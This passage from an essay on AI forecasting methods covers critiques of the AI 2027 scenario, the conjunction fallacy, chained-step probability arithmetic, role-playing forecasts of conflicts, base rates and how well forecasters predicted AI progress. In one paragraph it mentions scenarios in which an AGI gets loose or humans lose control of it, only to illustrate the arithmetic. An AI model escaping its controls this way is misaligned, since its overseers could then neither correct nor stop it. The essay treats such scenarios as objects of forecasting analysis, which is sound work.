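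A commenter thought Donald Trump's tariffs and export controls seemed to come from ego or whim, and objected that the equilibrium test fails for leaders like him. Mowshowitz partly anticipates this objection in the essay, where he grants that people do not always act in their own interests but asks writers to explain why when someone doesn't. A scenario can therefore include a president who responds to an insult, so long as the author states that assumption.

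The test is deliberately one-sided. AI Futures Project says it is a bad sign if no plausible scenario can be found in which a policy solves the hard problems, but finding one does not show that the policy is good. The group also says the test suits grand plans better than modest measures, which may help without solving the whole problem.

### The criticism that one story crowds out the rest

Saffron Huang, who works on AI's effects on society, criticised AI 2027 in a conversation published as Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. She said that it "flattens the future into some very extreme binaries", either extinction or expansion into space. She also objected to presenting one sequence of events while admitting enormous uncertainty. If almost any other sequence could also happen, readers have little reason to focus on this one.

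She also worried about the effect on people's choices. A polished story by forecasters with strong credentials can make the future seem inevitable, and AI 2027 gave her little idea of what she could do about it. A friend of hers in AI safety found it depressing. She thought it would have been better to publish it with policy recommendations.

According to Huang, Kokotajlo replied that the authors did not want a self-fulfilling prophecy but doubted they had that much influence. They planned to publish a positive vision later, and thought people would understand it better after seeing where the world was heading by default. He also preferred a broad public conversation to persuading a few powerful people in private.

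The AI Futures Project accepts much of the point about narrowing. In its essay on scrutiny, it calls anchoring on one scenario perhaps the biggest risk of writing one, and notes that people judge events to be more likely when they can easily imagine them. It recommends writing several scenarios and choosing policies that would also work in other scenarios. Kokotajlo and Lifland did not stay fixed on 2027 either. FutureSearch reported that by January 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for the superhuman programmer had slipped to late 2029 and Lifland's to early 2032, and that both dates then moved earlier by about a year and a half that spring.

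This is a reasonable answer for readers who follow the updates, but many people will read only the story. Probabilities beside its main turning points and more endings between extinction and triumph would help them.

Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) published the positive vision, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. They call it a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario describes something people could do, as Huang requested, but it is again a single detailed path.

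One reader admired the story's detail but thought it relied on too many assumptions about politics. The reader pointed out that by 2028, political leaders in the story seem to have accepted the AI safety community's view of a race to superintelligence. The reader also thought a president under pressure might take over the AI companies, a possibility that seemed to be missing from the story.

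## How well step-by-step forecasts do against base rates

Psychologists have found that detailed stories about the future tend to seem more likely than they are. Adding a detail to a forecast can't raise its probability, since the detail might turn out to be false, but it often makes the forecast more convincing. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone.

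### The invasion of Poland

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested this in July 1982 on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, and published the results in 1983. Most of the participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would then suspend relations.

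The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. These are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating. The suspension happens whenever both events happen, so the second number should have been no higher than the first.

A causal link between the events seems to mislead people. In another of their experiments, students read about a man picked at random from a health survey. Of the students, 58% thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than just to have had a heart attack. The share fell to 29% when the question combined one man's heart attack with a different man's age.

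Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together. Suppose an invasion of Poland has a 1% chance, and a diplomatic break has a 40% chance if the invasion happens. The chance of both is 0.4%. A forecaster who has just imagined the invasion has something like 40% in mind, and may not reduce it enough to account for how unlikely the invasion is.

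Answering Mowshowitz's question, "what happens in Y?", takes the kind of judgment that people find natural. The answer is fine as long as forecasters treat it as conditional on Y. They go wrong when they forget that Y may not happen, or that the fifth step of a story depends on the first four.

The Istanbul forecasters' answers are partly defensible, because nobody saw both questions. The group that read about Poland learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the other group may have overlooked, so perhaps the other group's estimate of 0.14% was too low. This defence does not work for the heart attacks, where each student saw both statements, but it does show that stories can help forecasters notice possibilities. Tversky and Kahneman agree that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

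### Steps and routes

Suppose a story has six steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given that the earlier ones did. The probability of the whole story is

0.8^6 ≈ 26%.

A reader who finds each step plausible and concludes that the ending is about 80% likely has overstated it by a factor of three.

Now suppose there are three independent routes to the same ending, each with a 26% chance. The ending fails to happen only if all three routes fail, so its probability is

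1 − (1 − 0.26)^3 ≈ 60%.

Someone who writes down only one of these routes, multiplies its steps correctly and reports 26% as the chance of the ending understates that chance by more than half. Tversky and Kahneman warn about this too, saying that scenarios make a careful plan's success look too likely compared with its failure, because the plan succeeds through one sequence of likely steps and can fail in many unlikely ways.

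Real routes are rarely independent. If the three routes share their first three steps and then separate, the ending has a probability of about 45%. Small errors in the probability of each step also change the result a lot. If each step in the six-step story actually has a 90% chance, the story's probability is 53%, double the first estimate. A forecaster who slightly underestimates every step can therefore dismiss an outcome that is more likely than not.

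People on both sides of the argument about AI can use this arithmetic. In *Stages of Survival*, an AGI may get loose because an owner frees it, makes a mistake or loosens control to gain an advantage, so showing that one of these is unlikely does not show that escape is unlikely. But extinction can also be written as a chain in which someone builds AGI, loses control of it and fails to regain control, and the AGI has goals that conflict with human survival. Survival then has several routes, since any of those steps could fail. Multiplying the steps makes whichever outcome is written as a chain look less likely, so a careful forecaster should also list the routes to the opposite outcome.

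### Predicting decisions in a conflict

The arithmetic depends on forecasters being able to estimate the steps. Many steps in an AI forecast are decisions by parties with conflicting interests, such as rival governments. Forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong ran the experiments that come closest to testing whether asking what each party would do helps predict such decisions.

Armstrong's *Role Playing* (2001) describes a way to forecast decisions made in conflicts. An administrator asks people to play the parties to a conflict and uses the decision they reach as the forecast. Armstrong recommends matching the real situation in key respects, including using players somewhat similar to the people they represent.

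In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) compared this method with two others on eight real conflicts. In one, Iraq and Syria moved troops to their border in 1975 in a dispute over the water of the Euphrates. Others included a takeover battle between American telephone companies and a pay dispute between sports team owners and their players. Green disguised the names and excluded answers from anyone who identified the real case.

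Some students read a description of a conflict and picked the most likely decision from a list, as did experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. Other students acted out the conflict. Each received information about one role, wore a name badge for it and met the other parties until they reached a decision.

Groups acting out the roles were right 62% of the time, while the game theorists and the students using their own judgment were each right 31% of the time. Picking at random would have been right 28% of the time. The acting groups did better than both other groups in all eight conflicts, by varying margins. In the water dispute, they were right 90% of the time and the game theorists 75%. In a protest by Dutch artists, the acting groups were right only 29% of the time and the game theorists 6%.

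These results leave open whether a person working alone could get the same benefit by imagining each party's position. Green and Armstrong tested this in *Role Thinking* (2011) by asking 103 second-year university students and 27 naval postgraduates to forecast decisions in nine conflicts, but the approach barely helped. Participants read about all the roles, predicted what each party would prefer and judged how likely each party was to get it, according to a 2014 blog post about the experiment, also titled *Role Thinking*.

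| Method | Forecasters | Conflicts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking at random | None | 8 or 9 | 28% |
| Unaided judgment | Students | 8 | 31% |
| Judgment with a knowledge of game theory | Game theorists | 8 | 31% |
| Thinking through each role | Students | 9 | 33% |
| Thinking through each role | Naval postgraduates | 9 | 31% |
| Acting the roles out | Groups of students | 8 | 62% |
| Acting the roles out | Groups of novices | 9 | 60% |

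A likely reason is that the outcome of a conflict depends on how the parties respond to each other. A union leader may refuse an offer because of how the employer made it, and the employer may then give way. People in a room go through these exchanges, but someone thinking alone has to guess each reaction and the reaction to that.

Experience and effort do not seem to make up for this. The game theorists who spent 40 minutes or more on a forecast did no better than those who spent less, and the more experienced did no better than the less experienced. Green likewise found in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* that experts using unaided judgment were little better than novices.

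The blog post fairly objects that the thinkers worked alone while the actors worked in groups, and discussion might have helped even without role-playing. Green and Armstrong assumed that groups of thinkers would do about as well as individuals, but did not test it. The 2005 results give that assumption some support. Green pooled the game theorists' opinions by taking their most common answer for each of the eight conflicts, and it was right in only three, compared with seven for the acting groups' most common decision.

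The sample is also small, at eight or nine conflicts, and nearly all of this research comes from Green and Armstrong. Participants chose from a short list of decisions, which the researchers had usually compiled after the conflict was over. Someone forecasting a real crisis has to think of the options first, and may leave out the one that happens.

Still, the results suggest that a lone forecaster would do poorly with the procedure reconstructed from *Stages of Survival*, because its third step, asking what each actor would do, is very close to what Green and Armstrong's participants did with little success. The errors also accumulate. If a forecast depends on three decisions in a row, and the forecaster has a one in three chance of getting each one right, all three will be right about 4% of the time. With 60% accuracy, the figure is about 22%. Both figures depend on the experimental results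 carrying over and the errors being independent, but they are a reason to spread probability over several possible decisions at each step instead of following only the likeliest.

It is better to recruit other people to play the actors, and to do so more than once. A single group was wrong in almost four cases out of ten, so one session of an AI crisis game is weak evidence. Armstrong also advises matching players to roles, which makes the method more suitable for forecasting what presidents and company directors will do than what a superintelligence will do, since no player resembles one.

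### The case for counting past cases

People who favour base rates think forecasters should start with what happened in similar cases, then adjust for the details. Every case feels special to someone who knows it well, and even a vivid account of its causes leaves out whatever the forecaster didn't think of. The outcomes of past cases reflect the effects of such missed factors, even if nobody ever identifies them.

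The best evidence for base rates is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take even when similar projects have run late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average but took 56, and fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted. Even when they assumed everything would go as badly as possible, their predictions averaged only 49 days.

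A student planning a thesis imagines analysing the data, writing the chapters and checking the references, but leaves out delays such as a week of flu or a supervisor's holiday. A student who based the estimate on how long last year's theses took would allow for such delays without having to predict any of them.

Green tested something similar on conflicts in his thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*. Some forecasters used structured analogies, which meant listing similar past conflicts, rating how similar they were and using their outcomes to make a forecast. They were right 45% of the time, which was better than experts without a formal method (about one in three) but worse than groups that simulated the conflict by acting out the roles (62%).

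The usual reply is that base rates mislead when nothing comparable has happened. Sometimes the problem is that several base rates are available and they disagree. Take the question of whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. A standard rule for events that have never happened, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, says that after n failures the chance of at least one success in the next k attempts is

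k / (n + k + 1).

By the end of 2022, there had been 63 International Mathematical Olympiads without an AI winning gold. Laplace's rule of succession therefore gives a 3/67 chance, or about 4%, of an AI winning gold in at least one of the next three. But AI researchers only proposed the Olympiad as a grand challenge in 2019, and counting just the three contests after that gives 3/7, or about 43%. The rule doesn't specify which count to use. Choosing one requires inside-view reasoning about why earlier machines failed and whether those reasons still apply.

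Supporters of base rates can answer that this is a reason to average the rates from several classes of past cases. They can also point out that people call their own situation unprecedented far too often.

### The 2022 tournament

AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025. Forecasters had given their probabilities three years earlier, in a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were subject experts, and others were superforecasters, people whose forecasts in earlier tournaments had been unusually accurate.

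According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters had given this result a 2.3% chance and the domain experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated AI's scores on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%.

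The experts' advantage on the four AI questions is weak evidence that they understood the causes while the superforecasters relied on base rates. One surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, could account for all four results. The experts also did worse than the superforecasters on green technology, where both groups were too optimistic. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

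Over the 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. This result favors the outside view, but the Forecasting Research Institute notes that many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, where such methods do well. Predicting no change does not help with a question such as when an AI will win its first gold medal.

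Forecasters who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about long-term risks than those who did badly, so the results give little evidence about who is right on extinction.

### Who expected too little from AI

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with various groups' predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

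Some of the misses were very large. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

Forecasts over shorter periods have sometimes been much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey that asked people to predict benchmark scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. But respondents underestimated the score on a cybersecurity benchmark by 20 percentage points.

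Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He attributes his errors mainly to how he read trends. Progress sped up in 2024 and the faster pace continued, but in early 2025 he could not tell whether it would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old pace and the new one.

Todd also misjudged the shape of the curve. If a score has doubled from 2% to 4%, a forecaster who expects the same proportional growth from 10% will predict 20%, while one who expects the same two-point gain will predict 12%. The forecasts differ this much even though neither forecaster imagined any events or asked what any actor would do. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his forecasts improved.

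Neither Todd's comparison nor the tournament can show whether step-by-step reasoning works, because both group forecasters by who they are rather than how they reasoned. An AI researcher may have beaten a superforecaster by working through the causes of progress, by knowing about unpublished results or just by extrapolating the right trend. Even AI 2027, whose early part has held up fairly well, drew on trends as well as step-by-step writing. Separating these explanations would require randomly assigning forecasters to different methods and giving them the same questions and information.

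Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, thinks much of the success came from following trends. Forecasters with good records on AI capabilities got their advantage by extrapolating straight lines on logarithmic graphs, even when the results sounded like science fiction. The same people did much worse on politics and culture, as Kokotajlo did in his 2021 story.

Nardo expects politics to matter more from now on, and lists questions that no one can answer from a graph, such as whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI or race to develop it. These questions resemble the ones on which Green's role-playing groups did best. But the conflicts Green's groups acted out were about pay, takeovers and water, and people role-playing a negotiation over AI would have to judge a technology whose abilities have surprised most of the people who study it.
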